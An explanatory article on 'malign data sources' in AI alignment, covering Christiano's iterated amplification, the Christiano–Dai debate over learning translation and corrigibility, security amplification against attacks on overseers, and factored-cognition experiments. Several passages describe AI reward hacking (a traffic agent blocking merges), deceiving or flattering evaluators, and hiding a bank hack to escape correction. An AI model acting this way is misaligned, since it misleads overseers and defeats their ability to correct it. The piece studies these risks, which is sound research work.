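# Malign data sources: learning from, or consulting, a useful source that may manipulate

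## What a malign data source is

A malign data source is a source of information or examples that is useful to an AI system or a person, but whose outputs are partly optimised against the interests of whoever uses it. The source may be a group of people, a body of text, another AI model or a message from a stranger. The harm can reach an AI system through training, when developers teach the system to behave as the source does, or when the system asks the source a question and acts on the answer.

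The term "malign data source" comes from Paul Christiano, who ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models (Filan, 2021). In 2018 Christiano held a contest, *Prize for probable problems*, for people who could point out likely flaws in his plan for building safe AI. He awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the plan, for a post on the difficulty of learning helpful and correctable behaviour in small pieces, and for the discussion around it. In their exchanges that year, the two disagreed about an AI that learns to translate from human translators. Christiano called the humans in that example a "useful but potentially malign data source", and argued that he could set that problem aside from the one he was working on.

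### How AI systems learn from people

Most ways of building a capable AI system use human behaviour at some point, so humans are the most important data source in practice.

The simplest method is imitation learning. A developer records someone doing a task. For example, a recording of a driver might pair what the driver saw at each moment with what the driver did. Training then adjusts the model until it produces the same action in the same scene. The model is scored only on how closely it matches the driver. If the driver habitually cuts off cyclists, a model that does the same scores better than one that gives way to them.

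Pretraining on human text applies the same idea to language. The developer trains the model on a huge collection of books, web pages and forum posts to predict what comes next at each point in the text. Developers filter the collection, but nobody could read all of it, and it contains advertising, propaganda and fraud as well as textbooks. To predict the next line of a sales letter well, a model needs some grasp of how sales letters persuade their readers. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sketches the stages that would probably follow pretraining for the first truly dangerous AI. Developers would train it to answer questions, then give it "agency training", which is practice at acting in the world, mostly in coding and office work.

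Those later stages rely on reinforcement learning, which does not require a demonstrator to copy. The system tries actions, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. Over many rounds, the system can find strategies that no human showed it. But someone has to supply the reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward formula for a task such as "write a helpful answer".

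Training on human approval avoids this by learning the reward too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a scheme in which users give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns a reward function from that feedback, and the agent is trained on this learned reward by reinforcement learning. The human whose judgements or demonstrations train a system is called its overseer. Developers of frontier language models typically use this kind of training to correct problems they notice early, and patch rarer ones after release. The overseer's judgement is therefore also a data source, and anything that can mislead the overseer can affect what the system learns.

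Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, combines imitation with delegation. It starts with a model that imitates a human at small tasks. A human splits a harder task into parts, gives them to many copies of the model and puts their answers together. This group is slow and expensive, so the developers train a faster model to imitate its output. The new model replaces the old one and the cycle repeats, each time with more capable assistants. The argument for safety resembles mathematical induction. If the first model is harmless and every round preserves harmlessness, then the last model is harmless.

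In *Corrigibility*, a post of June 2017, Christiano based that induction on corrigibility, which he thought was more robust than harmlessness. He called an agent corrigible if, among other things, it helps people find and correct its mistakes and leaves them in effective control. He expected a corrigible agent to notice and manage small drifts in its values from one round to the next, as long as they didn't destroy its corrigibility. The argument still needs a sound starting point, which is a human whose behaviour the system copies.

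### Intent alignment

The dispute over malign data sources depends on a narrow meaning of the word "alignment". In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". By the time of his interview with Filan, he was calling this "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses of the word.

Christiano's analogy is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because his definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An AI that believes H likes apples, and goes to the shop for apples, is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Teaching it that H prefers oranges would make it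 a better assistant but wouldn't make it more aligned. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the proposal as splitting the problem into motivation and competence.

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something, and he thought "what H wants" even more troublesome. The definition is still precise enough to show why malign data sources are a difficult case for it. If the assistant asks a swindler for investment advice, believes the answer and passes it on to H, it is still trying to help, and so is still aligned, even though H loses money. But if a developer trains an AI to imitate the swindler, the AI may learn to swindle as well as learn about markets, and then it would not be aligned with the clients it cheats. Christiano and Dai disagreed about whether a solution to alignment ought to cover such cases.

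### Three conditions

A data source is anything whose outputs a system trains on or consults. It is malign if it is useful, optimisation against the user's interests has shaped some of its outputs, and the user cannot easily separate those outputs from the good ones.

A malign source poses a dilemma only if it is useful. Users can simply delete a spam folder, for example, because they lose nothing of value. A source is useful if the user would lose something significant by giving it up, such as a skill that is hard to find elsewhere or an advantage over competitors who keep using it.

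The condition about separation is there for a similar reason. A user who can easily tell the good outputs from the bad will keep the good ones and discard the rest. Often the outputs are hard to sort for the same reason the source is attractive. For example, a client who could check every sentence of a lawyer's advice would hardly need the lawyer. The condition can hold even if a user could sort the outputs correctly, provided that doing so would take more time and money than the source is worth.

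Christiano explained the word "malign" in another exchange with Dai, who had asked how anyone could show that an AI would not lead its human controller to false philosophical conclusions. Christiano replied that it just means "actively optimizing for something bad". He added that an AI that is not malign could still do enormous damage through incompetence, even blowing up the world. Whether a process is malign therefore depends on what it is aiming at, regardless of how much harm it does.

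The opposite of malign is benign. In *Corrigibility* Christiano wrote that a benign agent "optimizes in accordance with our preferences", a definition that suits agents but does not obviously apply to a thermometer or a map. In his exchange with Dai he used the word more loosely and called a window benign, even though someone could see a sight through it that would drive them mad. The looser sense is better for data sources, because many of them have no preferences. In this sense, a benign source is any source that is not malign, and it can still be wrong. Christiano was stricter about policies, which are rules that fix what a system does for each possible input. He required a benign policy to be benign for all inputs. By that standard, an adviser who answers 999 questions honestly and uses the thousandth to manipulate the client is not benign.

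None of this requires conscious ill will, because optimisation here means that some process picks outputs according to their effects. Suppose that a news site tries ten headlines for every story and keeps the one that draws the most clicks. If misleading headlines draw more clicks, the site will fill up with them, even if every editor would prefer to inform the public. Clicks are not bad in themselves, so Christiano's phrase needs some interpretation to fit this case. A workable reading is that optimisation runs against users when it gets closer to its target by making their beliefs or decisions worse. The headline test meets that description as long as misleading headlines draw more clicks, and stops meeting it if readers learn to avoid the site in response.

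In discussing his definition of alignment, Christiano warned against inferring motive from selection. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that a human is trying to maximise it. Similarly, finding that some pressure has shaped a source does not establish what the source is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. For someone who wants to use the data, an easier question is whether its outputs were selected partly for their effect on people like them.

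A source is therefore malign for a particular person or group. A negotiator's private notes on how to wear down the other side are useful training material for colleagues, but what the negotiator says across the table is a malign source for the other side.

### Failures that look similar

A noisy source's errors are unrelated to their consequences. Some readings come out high and others low, so averaging helps. With a hundred independent readings, the typical error of the average is a tenth of the typical error of one. Averaging does little against a source that errs wherever an error serves its purpose. For example, a hundred product reviews that the manufacturer bought give a buyer about as much information as one.

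A biased source errs consistently in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased, but its owner can measure the offset with a known weight and subtract it from later readings. This remedy is unreliable against an active optimiser, which can respond to the correction. If buyers learn to discount a dealer's claims, the dealer can inflate them further to compensate. A fixed archive of text cannot respond to anyone, which makes it easier to study. It can still manipulate readers if its writers anticipated their corrections.

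Christiano was most concerned to distinguish malignity from incompetence. The practical difference appears as a source becomes more capable: an incompetent source gets better at helping, whereas a malign one gets better at causing harm and making it look accidental.

An honest source that a third party has tampered with is harder to classify. An intruder might add false entries to a medical database, and machine-learning researchers call the deliberate planting of bad training examples data poisoning. The result can be as harmful as the output of a malign source, and the database and the intruder taken together do count as one. The two cases are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. The user of a tampered database can try to get back to the honest original by restricting access or comparing the current entries with an older copy. These remedies don't help with a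 propagandist's archive, because the authentic copy is itself misleading.

A badly chosen reward does its damage from another direction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of which Christiano was also an author, sorted accidents in machine learning partly by whether they come from having the wrong objective function. The designers want one thing and reward another, and the system pursues what they reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea an exact form. Write J_true(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect, under the reward that the designers care about. Write J_proxy(π) for its expected return under the imperfect substitute that they train on. The proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies π and π′,

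J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

Under this standard, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Proxies that meet it are rare, even among those that look like harmless simplifications of the true reward.

An experiment with simulated traffic shows what can happen when the standard fails. An agent regulating the traffic earned reward for a high average speed, and a more capable version learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway at all. The cars already on the highway kept up their speed while the others sat waiting, and the mean commute grew longer. The harmful optimisation came entirely from the agent, not from manipulative examples, and its designers could in principle have fixed the problem by replacing their carelessly set target with a better one. An AI that learns from a manipulative source, by contrast, can have a sensible target, such as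 predicting the source accurately, and absorb the manipulation in the course of meeting it.

Lastly, harmful goals can arise inside the learner even when its data are clean. Christiano gave an extreme example in 2016, using the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to simpler ones. He argued that some simple programs would simulate whole universes, that some of those universes would contain agents with preferences, and that these agents would have a reason to bend the predictions to influence whoever relied on them. The predictor's observations could all be accurate, because the problem would lie in the hypotheses it uses to explain them. The argument, later restated in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, remains contested, including by commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

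### Four cases

An honest doctor may recommend a treatment in the sincere but mistaken belief that it works. The doctor is a useful source whose error the patient can't easily spot, but also a benign one, because nothing selected the error for its effect on the patient. The verdict changes a little if the belief came from a journal in which a drug company had published its favourable trials and buried the others. The doctor's motives are still good, but the advice now carries the company's optimisation. A system that learned from this doctor would absorb the company's influence even though the doctor never intended it. The definition depends on a source's outputs and what shaped them, so a sincere person can pass on someone else's manipulation.

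A salesman who knows his product well and works on commission is a clear example of a malign data source. He can tell a customer more about the machine than any independent reviewer, which is why the customer asks him, but he chooses what to mention, and in what order, to help close the sale. The customer can trust some of his answers more than others, because he has no motive to mislead anyone about how to switch the machine on but a strong motive to mislead them about whether a cheaper model would do. The problem is worst when a question both requires his expertise and affects his commission. His incentives, rather than his knowledge, make him malign. An equally knowledgeable salesman may make almost no attempt to manipulate his customers if he depends on their repeat business and they will find out the truth within a week.

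The flatterer is a less obvious case, because flatterers rarely want to hurt anyone. They want approval, and they have found that pleasant falsehoods earn it. In an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons described a formal account of deception that fits the type well. On this account, a system trained on human approval deceives when the human overestimates how well things have gone and rates the outcome higher than they would under the policy that is otherwise optimal. Together, these conditions capture a false belief that someone induces in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. They don't require malice. They don't require a false statement either, since the system can steer events to a point where the human draws the wrong conclusion unaided. The flatterer is therefore malign, on the reading that optimisation counts when it gains from the user's worse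 beliefs. An honest optimist can also leave a listener with an overestimate, but is only mistaken, because they don't choose their words to produce it.

Dai raised a case that falls between the flatterer and the optimist. An AI that sincerely wants to help might, at its user's request, produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He suggested that an AI trying to find out how the world could be better for people could in effect be searching for inputs on which their values give the wrong answer. Under Christiano's definition, this counts as incompetence, since the AI means well. That is right if the AI also checks whether its arguments are true and sometimes fails. It is much harder to accept if the AI selects arguments only by whether they convince the user, because persuasive errors then pass as easily as truths, and the AI's good intentions don't filter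 them out. The definition doesn't clearly settle this case, and probably can't without a more precise account of what it is for a system to be trying to do something.

A data source can be malign even if everything it reports is true. Suppose that newcomers make up a tenth of a city's population and commit 100 of its 1,000 burglaries in a year. A propagandist publishes accurate reports of those 100 and ignores the other 900. The reports are useful, since each gives a real date and address. But a reader who knew the city only through them would conclude that newcomers commit all the burglaries, and a model that learned to predict the reports would put the probability that a newcomer committed a given burglary near 1, when the true figure is 0.1. Checking the reports one by one would not reveal the problem, because each is accurate. To see that the selection is misleading, the user needs information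 about the other 900 burglaries from another source.

### Learning from a source and consulting it

Learning from a source means training a system on its outputs, so that the system's behaviour comes to resemble or depend on them. Consulting a source means asking it a question and using the answer without training on it. A law student who spends years in a partner's office learns from the partner, while a client who phones the partner for an opinion consults them.

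Learning from a source and consulting it differ in where the source's influence ends up. What a system learns stays in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and may affect its behavior long afterwards in situations unrelated to the source. An answer to a question affects the decision at hand and whatever follows from it. But a source that answers questions can adapt to the question and the person asking, unlike a stack of old recordings. Although consulting leaves the system's own aims unchanged, Christiano wrote that a useful but potentially malign source is a possible problem "whether you learn from the data source or merely consult it".

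Real systems combine consulting a source with learning from it. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies is consulting the pages it finds, and if its developers later train a new model on those conversations, the new model learns from the same pages indirectly. Training on human approval involves consulting an overseer and then learning from the overseer's verdicts. In iterated amplification, a human directs and consults many copies of the current model, and the next model learns from what the group produces using their answers. A manipulative answer from a single consultation can therefore have a lasting effect on how the next system behaves.

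Christiano also doubted that one remedy could cover every malign source, because the right response depends on the details of the source. He thought that dealing with human translators would require reasoning about human psychology. In his other example, messages from aliens, people would need to coordinate so that nobody used the messages.

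## The translation example: human skill that cannot be taken in safe pieces

Iterated amplification depends on splitting hard tasks into parts, and Dai proposed translation as a task that is hard to split. Someone who grew up speaking French and English can turn a French sentence into good English within seconds, but couldn't write down the rules they use. In Christiano's description, the person has seen many phrases x paired with their translations f(x), and has learned to predict f(x) for new phrases. They may be able to access what they have learned only by translating another phrase. Dai compared this knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network, which can be accessed only through the kind of inputs the network learned from. For a translator, those inputs are whole sentences with some context.

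Other skills have the same problem. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, Dai asked about creative insight, where someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and then a solution appears without any visible working. Christiano agreed that this was the same case as translation.

To give an AI system such a skill, a developer must therefore show people long inputs and train the system on their answers. But a long input can also change how the reader behaves.

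### How a text can corrupt its translator

Christiano used the word "attack" for a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as threats, tricks, or arguments clever enough to convince someone to sabotage a project they had been helping with. Suppose a translator reaches page 30 of a forty-page French pamphlet and finds an argument that persuades her to hide the pamphlet's contents from English readers, so she deliberately mistranslates the last ten pages. The first thirty pages are still translated well, and the last ten are still in fluent English, so someone who can't read French can't easily find the change.

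Training a system on her work will teach it French, but may also teach it to falsify a translation whenever it encounters an argument of that kind. Better imitation does not help because, as Christiano pointed out, inputs that cause humans to behave badly would also cause a competent imitator of humans to behave badly.

Iterated amplification makes such an attack more dangerous because many copies of a system work on the same problem and exchange messages. The alignment researcher William Saunders explained in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that a corrupted copy can try to pass the attack on to others, and that a larger group is more likely to contain a corrupted copy. If each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting an attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 copies will meet one.

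### Why more copies do not help

Christiano distinguished attacks from chance failures. As an example of a chance failure, he imagined feeling an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Reliability amplification is the problem of combining agents that usually cooperate into a group that fails much less often, perhaps on one day in a billion. This is plausible because the agents can vote. If three copies of an agent vote on every decision and each fails independently on one day in a million, two of them will fail on the same day about three times in a trillion days.

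The calculation works only if the failures are independent, and an attack makes them happen together. An argument that convinces one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project will convince all ten, because they reason in the same way, so their vote would be unanimous but wrong.

Security amplification is the problem of combining cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Showing the same text to more people achieves nothing, so Christiano proposed changing what each of them sees.

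### Splitting a query until it is too simple to carry an attack

Christiano supposes that every query has some measurable complexity. The simplest attack on an individual has complexity k_A. The group answers a query by repeatedly splitting it into simpler queries until it reaches "foundational" queries of complexity k₀, which it can't split further. If k₀ is lower than k_A, as Christiano hopes, the group can split any query complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one.

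An attacker then has to find an input that still does harm after the group has broken it into pieces, which should be harder than finding one that corrupts a single reader. Christiano hoped to repeat the process by building groups out of groups. Each repetition should raise the complexity of the simplest successful attack, until nobody could find one in practice.

He called one procedure for doing this meta-execution. Each worker gets a short message instead of the whole input, such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer to material the worker can pass on or ask questions about without looking at it. Christiano illustrated the benefit with a person who behaves badly whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, some workers would see the words separately, and others would handle descriptions of their combined meaning. An attacker would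 have to create a situation in which a worker was likely to come up with the phrase, rather than simply writing it, and workers could make this difficult by randomly varying their wording.

To say whether a piece is simpler than the query it came from, Christiano needed a definition of complexity. He imagined picking a query at random by some mixture of strategies, none of them actively evil. He might type random characters, for example, or ask about an event in his life. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

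k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each extra bit halves a query's probability. A long but routine question can be less complex than a short string of odd words, because the routine question is more likely to come up when nobody is trying to cause harm.

One of the strategies in the mixture makes pieces simpler than wholes. Half of the time, the process picks a random query and then picks one of the N pieces that arise in answering it. Suppose that the piece Q′ could come from any of several larger queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Each of them contributes its own probability, divided by N for the choice of piece and by 2 because the process uses this strategy half of the time. Other strategies can only add to the total, so

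µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The piece is simpler than all of the larger queries if it is more probable than each of them. The inequality guarantees this as long as no larger query accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their combined probability, which means that someone who sees only the piece has at most a 1/(2N) chance of guessing which query it came from. If every query has 16 pieces, the limit is 1/32. Identifying one of 32 equally likely possibilities takes five bits of information, so each piece must leave out about five bits about the original query.

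Sometimes the missing information doesn't matter. In Christiano's example, a worker is asked when some event happened. The question could arise while someone is working out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, but the worker can look up the date without knowing which. In translation, however, the missing information often determines the meaning. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and a worker who sees only that word can't tell which is right. The rest of the sentence would usually settle it, but the piece is safe because the worker can't see the rest.

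Christiano did not think his definition of complexity could be the right one, and expected researchers to find a better one. Any replacement would face a similar tension, because the only way to protect workers from a text is to keep them from reading it, which they need to do to translate it well.

### How small the pieces would have to be

Christiano also estimated how simple a query must be for a careful overseer to handle it safely. Someone who writes a test query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce about two million. He suspected that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On that assumption, a year's work by ten people is equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random queries. He concluded that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random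 queries contained an attack.

He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ (100 million) queries not to contain an attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. Both figures are intuitions, and he didn't know where in that range, which spans a factor of 10²², attacks would begin to appear. The proposed test is also limited because testers can only count the attacks they notice. An overseer who has been persuaded to sabotage the project and keep quiet about it may look just like one who is still cooperating.

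In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders worked out how much an overseer could read under these limits. A set of 10⁸ possible inputs covers any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about ten words of typical English, which is more predictable. A set of 10³⁰ covers about 38 words of typical English. Many ordinary sentences therefore fall in the range where Christiano was unsure, and a paragraph is usually well beyond it.

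Saunders called a person who works under such limits a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can. He warned that readers could become overconfident if they pictured the high-bandwidth version, which is easier to understand, but relied on Christiano's optimism about the low-bandwidth one.

The low-bandwidth version is much less like a person. The set of possible inputs is finite, so someone could in principle record the human's answer to each one and replace the human with a lookup table. At 200,000 answers a year, one person would take 500 years to fill in a table of 10⁸ entries. Saunders concluded that if you doubt that many copies of a lookup table could do a task together, you should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. He described the approach as humans working out how to reason explicitly, and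 AI then learning from that reasoning. The translator's skill is hard to include because she can't make it explicit.

### The impoverished overseer

Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to go on splitting tasks, even though no worker would see a whole French sentence and the translations would get worse. He wrote that after enough rounds the system might not know French at all, and might be able to offer only advice such as consulting a dictionary. He called the remaining human, who can respond only to the billion most common queries, an "impoverished overseer".

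He did not expect all of the skill to disappear. He suggested that workers could translate a text by building a detailed representation of its meaning and then expressing that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning of a sentence, the system would cut it in two, ask for the plausible meanings of each half, and ask which combinations made sense. At each step, workers could check whether a phrase was an idiom or search a database for similar uses.

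Dai tested this proposal with a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children in a class, some of whom couldn't sit still. Christiano sketched how the system would arrive at one reading. He said it would have to go a lot deeper to reach the other reading he thought Dai had in mind, and he wasn't sure it could do so without a very large database search. A fluent reader can sometimes notice such a reading without any search.

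Mistakes are also harder to correct in a system of this kind. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, training can adjust every weight that contributed to the error. But if the work is spread over an enormous tree of small questions, someone has to find out which answers were wrong. Dai pointed out that a programmer debugging translation software can use their own feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result makes sense. A worker who sees only fragments can't do that. One possible fix is to start from a corrected translation and trace back through the tree to see which answers would have to change, but Dai doubted that this would work when the misjudgement was spread over a large part of the tree.

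Saunders quoted Christiano, who took some encouragement from a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. The judge sees at most one pixel of the image. A debater might claim that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then defend the claim about the ears with a simpler claim about two lines that meet at an angle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge can look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a system that divides up the work could classify images by following the same claims in reverse.

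The game is better evidence about checking an answer than about finding one. The honest debater can recognise the cat in the usual way and then choose claims that support that answer. A system of low-bandwidth workers would have to find the same claims without anyone having recognised the cat first.

Christiano proposed using outside sources for whatever the impoverished overseer can't reconstruct. The system would need to learn a good policy for using information in its environment, including human expertise. It might hire a translator, for example, or study a collection of translated books. The danger remains, since the translator may still have been corrupted by something she read. These human translators are the potentially malign source for which the problem is named. Christiano acknowledged that using outside information requires weighing benefits against risks. He claimed only that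 his proposal might isolate this problem from the problem of training the AI.

### Dai's dilemma

Losing its skill at French might be tolerable if the system remained safe. But Dai argued in a prize-winning post that splitting tasks could also destroy the knowledge that was supposed to make the system safe. Christiano's plan needs the system to learn corrigibility, which includes being helpful and keeping the user in control, from a human. Dai suspected that people know how to be helpful the way they know how to translate.

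He supported this by considering what he does when he tries to help someone. He builds a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean by their request. Then he looks for a course of action that satisfies the request, respects their values and, most importantly, leaves them in control. Much of this depends on background knowledge and judgement that he can't put into words. Workers who see only small pieces of a request can't apply that knowledge and judgement. He argued that the overseer would therefore take everything too literally, often without realising that a sentence had another meaning.

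The system could try to recover this knowledge from outside, as it would with French, but it would face the original choice again. If it learns from people in large pieces, it risks corrupting them and then learning a corrupted idea of what it means to be helpful, but if it learns in small pieces, it won't get all the information it needs. Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he could not see how. He also asked what such a system would gain from its elaborate structure if most of its understanding of people had to come from ordinary machine learning.

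Christiano had anticipated this kind of objection when he announced the contest. One of his examples of an obstacle that might completely defeat his approach was that important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person but also impossible to split safely.

Christiano's main reply was that Dai had counted too many failures as failures of corrigibility. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into a bank without being detected because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had weakened the ways people normally give it feedback.

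The distinction matters because avoiding each kind of failure takes different knowledge. An AI needs a detailed picture of its user to avoid every harmful misunderstanding, but Christiano thought it may need much less to avoid deliberately escaping correction, because it has to do something in particular to behave incorrigibly. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never did such things and that became more competent as more copies worked together. It wouldn't have to understand people well from the start. He thought a reasonably capable system would avoid hacking the bank, and that even if it made that mistake, its users could still correct it and it would keep improving.

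Dai acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a note to his post saying he had used the word differently. Christiano called the post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" and said his own public writing had been unclear. They still disagreed about how much an impoverished overseer could learn. Dai worried that the system would either refuse everything except literal, mechanical tasks or keep making mistakes like the one with the bank. He also doubted whether it could remain competitive with other AI systems.

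Christiano's distinction answers part of the dilemma. If small pieces make the system clumsy but still willing to accept correction, its users have a chance to repair the damage. The distinction does less to answer Dai's concern about large pieces. A system that learns about helpfulness from manipulated people may also learn to resist correction, which would be a failure of corrigibility by Christiano's own standard.

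Keeping the core corrigible is also difficult. Christiano gave the example of a group that asks one worker what the user wants, then asks another which behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they make the system pursue its own estimate of the user's values, even where that conflicts with the user's ability to correct it. He preferred to ask what the system should do, given its best guess about the user's values, because this allows the answer that it should check with the user first. To choose the better question, the overseer has to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and Christiano considered this an important unsolved theoretical problem.

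### A group of safe parts

Even if no worker sees an attack, the group may do something harmful. Eric Langlois won $3,000 in Christiano's contest for an objection along these lines. He argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, which means it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. For example, one pointer could hold the contents of a computer's memory, and another could record which part to read next. Workers who followed simple local instructions would then be running a program that none of them had seen.

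Langlois worried that an attacker could supply the program. He compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a computer without adding any code of their own, by making it run fragments of its existing software in a different order. Each fragment is legitimate, but the sequence does what the attacker wants. Similarly, a carefully constructed input might lead a group of honest workers to produce any output at all, even though each of them answered a harmless question correctly.

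The objection does not prove that every system of this kind has such inputs. Langlois recognised that a framework in which someone could build an agent that runs arbitrary programs is different from a particular agent that runs whatever program a stranger gives it. But he thought any agent useful enough to answer general questions would probably have this weakness, because systems become Turing complete very easily. Christiano described the objection as an intuition pump for why security amplification is likely to be harder than it first appears.

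Saunders added a further problem, which Langlois included in his entry. If the designers have to accept that harmful inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find, showing each worker less information could make matters worse, because nobody would see enough to recognise the attack. A translator who reads the whole pamphlet might be persuaded by it, but she might also notice that it was written to persuade her.

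Saunders received the remaining $2,000 of the prize money for his post on high- and low-bandwidth overseers. Christiano said it clearly explained a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about his scheme. He later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible.

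### What people lose when they see only a part

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult work in small, separate pieces. Whether they can is partly an empirical question, and researchers can study it without advanced AI. The experiments described in this literature so far used human participants and gave them far more than ten words to read, so they tested an easier version of the task than Christiano's security argument requires. Saunders reasoned that if this high-bandwidth version fails, the low-bandwidth version will fail too.

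*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment from September to November 2018 in which people took turns at programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed their code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had set out a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers was reluctant to draw a general conclusion, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

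The main drawback in that experiment was the time people spent catching up. An experiment by Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, was closer to the translation problem because it tested whether people could judge the meaning of a text without reading all of it. Saunders was one of the researchers.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations intended to undermine it. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the rest of the argument. The researchers accepted a claim only if the participants considered every step likely to be valid.

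The analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. When participants saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 65% for a shorter version of the arguments and 55% for the claims alone. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. The method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

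Even these figures may overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and did so separately for each length of argument. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and under other rules the accuracy for the fullest arguments fell as low as 55%. Ought described the method as brittle in its current form, and could not say whether the longer arguments were really better than the shorter ones.

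The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages, because many of them came from meaning spread across the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and made this clear in several places, for instance by mentioning that one of them had graduated from college. The second expert could not fit those hints into a short quotation. According to the researchers, a quotation alone might make such a claim more than 60% likely, while the full review would bring the probability below 10%.

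True claims had a similar problem. A reviewer may never write that a film is good, but may describe its scenes so warmly that any reader would understand. The researchers examined one paragraph that was clearly positive as a whole, although no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. They expected larger arguments with more steps to capture such things better, but had not yet tested this. Many of the mistakes had simpler causes, such as poorly chosen claims or badly constructed arguments, which more careful preparation could reduce. It is less clear that preparation could help with a paragraph's warmth, which a reader picks up from the whole and, like the translator, might struggle to explain.

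## What imitation guarantees and what it passes on

A system that closely imitates a corrupted translator will falsify translations when she would. It will also avoid whatever she would never do, which some researchers see as a reason to expect imitators to be safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction.

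### The argument from good imitation

Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. They add that very few people would accept human extinction if they did gain such control, and that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. A system that took control of humanity and then let it die out would be easy to tell apart from a human. Training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from people, and therefore less likely to act this way. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation has to defend every step of their account very carefully.

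The historical premise is less secure than it sounds, because nobody has had the means to control the world. Some rulers have wanted to, but their failure doesn't show what they would have done with more power. A system with human motives that ran as a million fast copies might have the means. The argument is more reassuring about extinction than about tyranny, since even a tyrant usually wants people to rule.

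Cohen and Hutter limited their claim to extinction and to systems that only imitate, so it gives no reassurance about ordinary manipulation. People lie to, flatter and defraud one another every day, and a system that did so as often as they do would be imitating them accurately. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous, and want regulators to treat them differently. Current frontier language models don't fit neatly into either category, because their training combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

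### How an imitator might depart from its source

Cohen and Hutter also answered six arguments that imitators could cause a catastrophe. In several of these, a learner matches its source on the training data and then does something its source never would.

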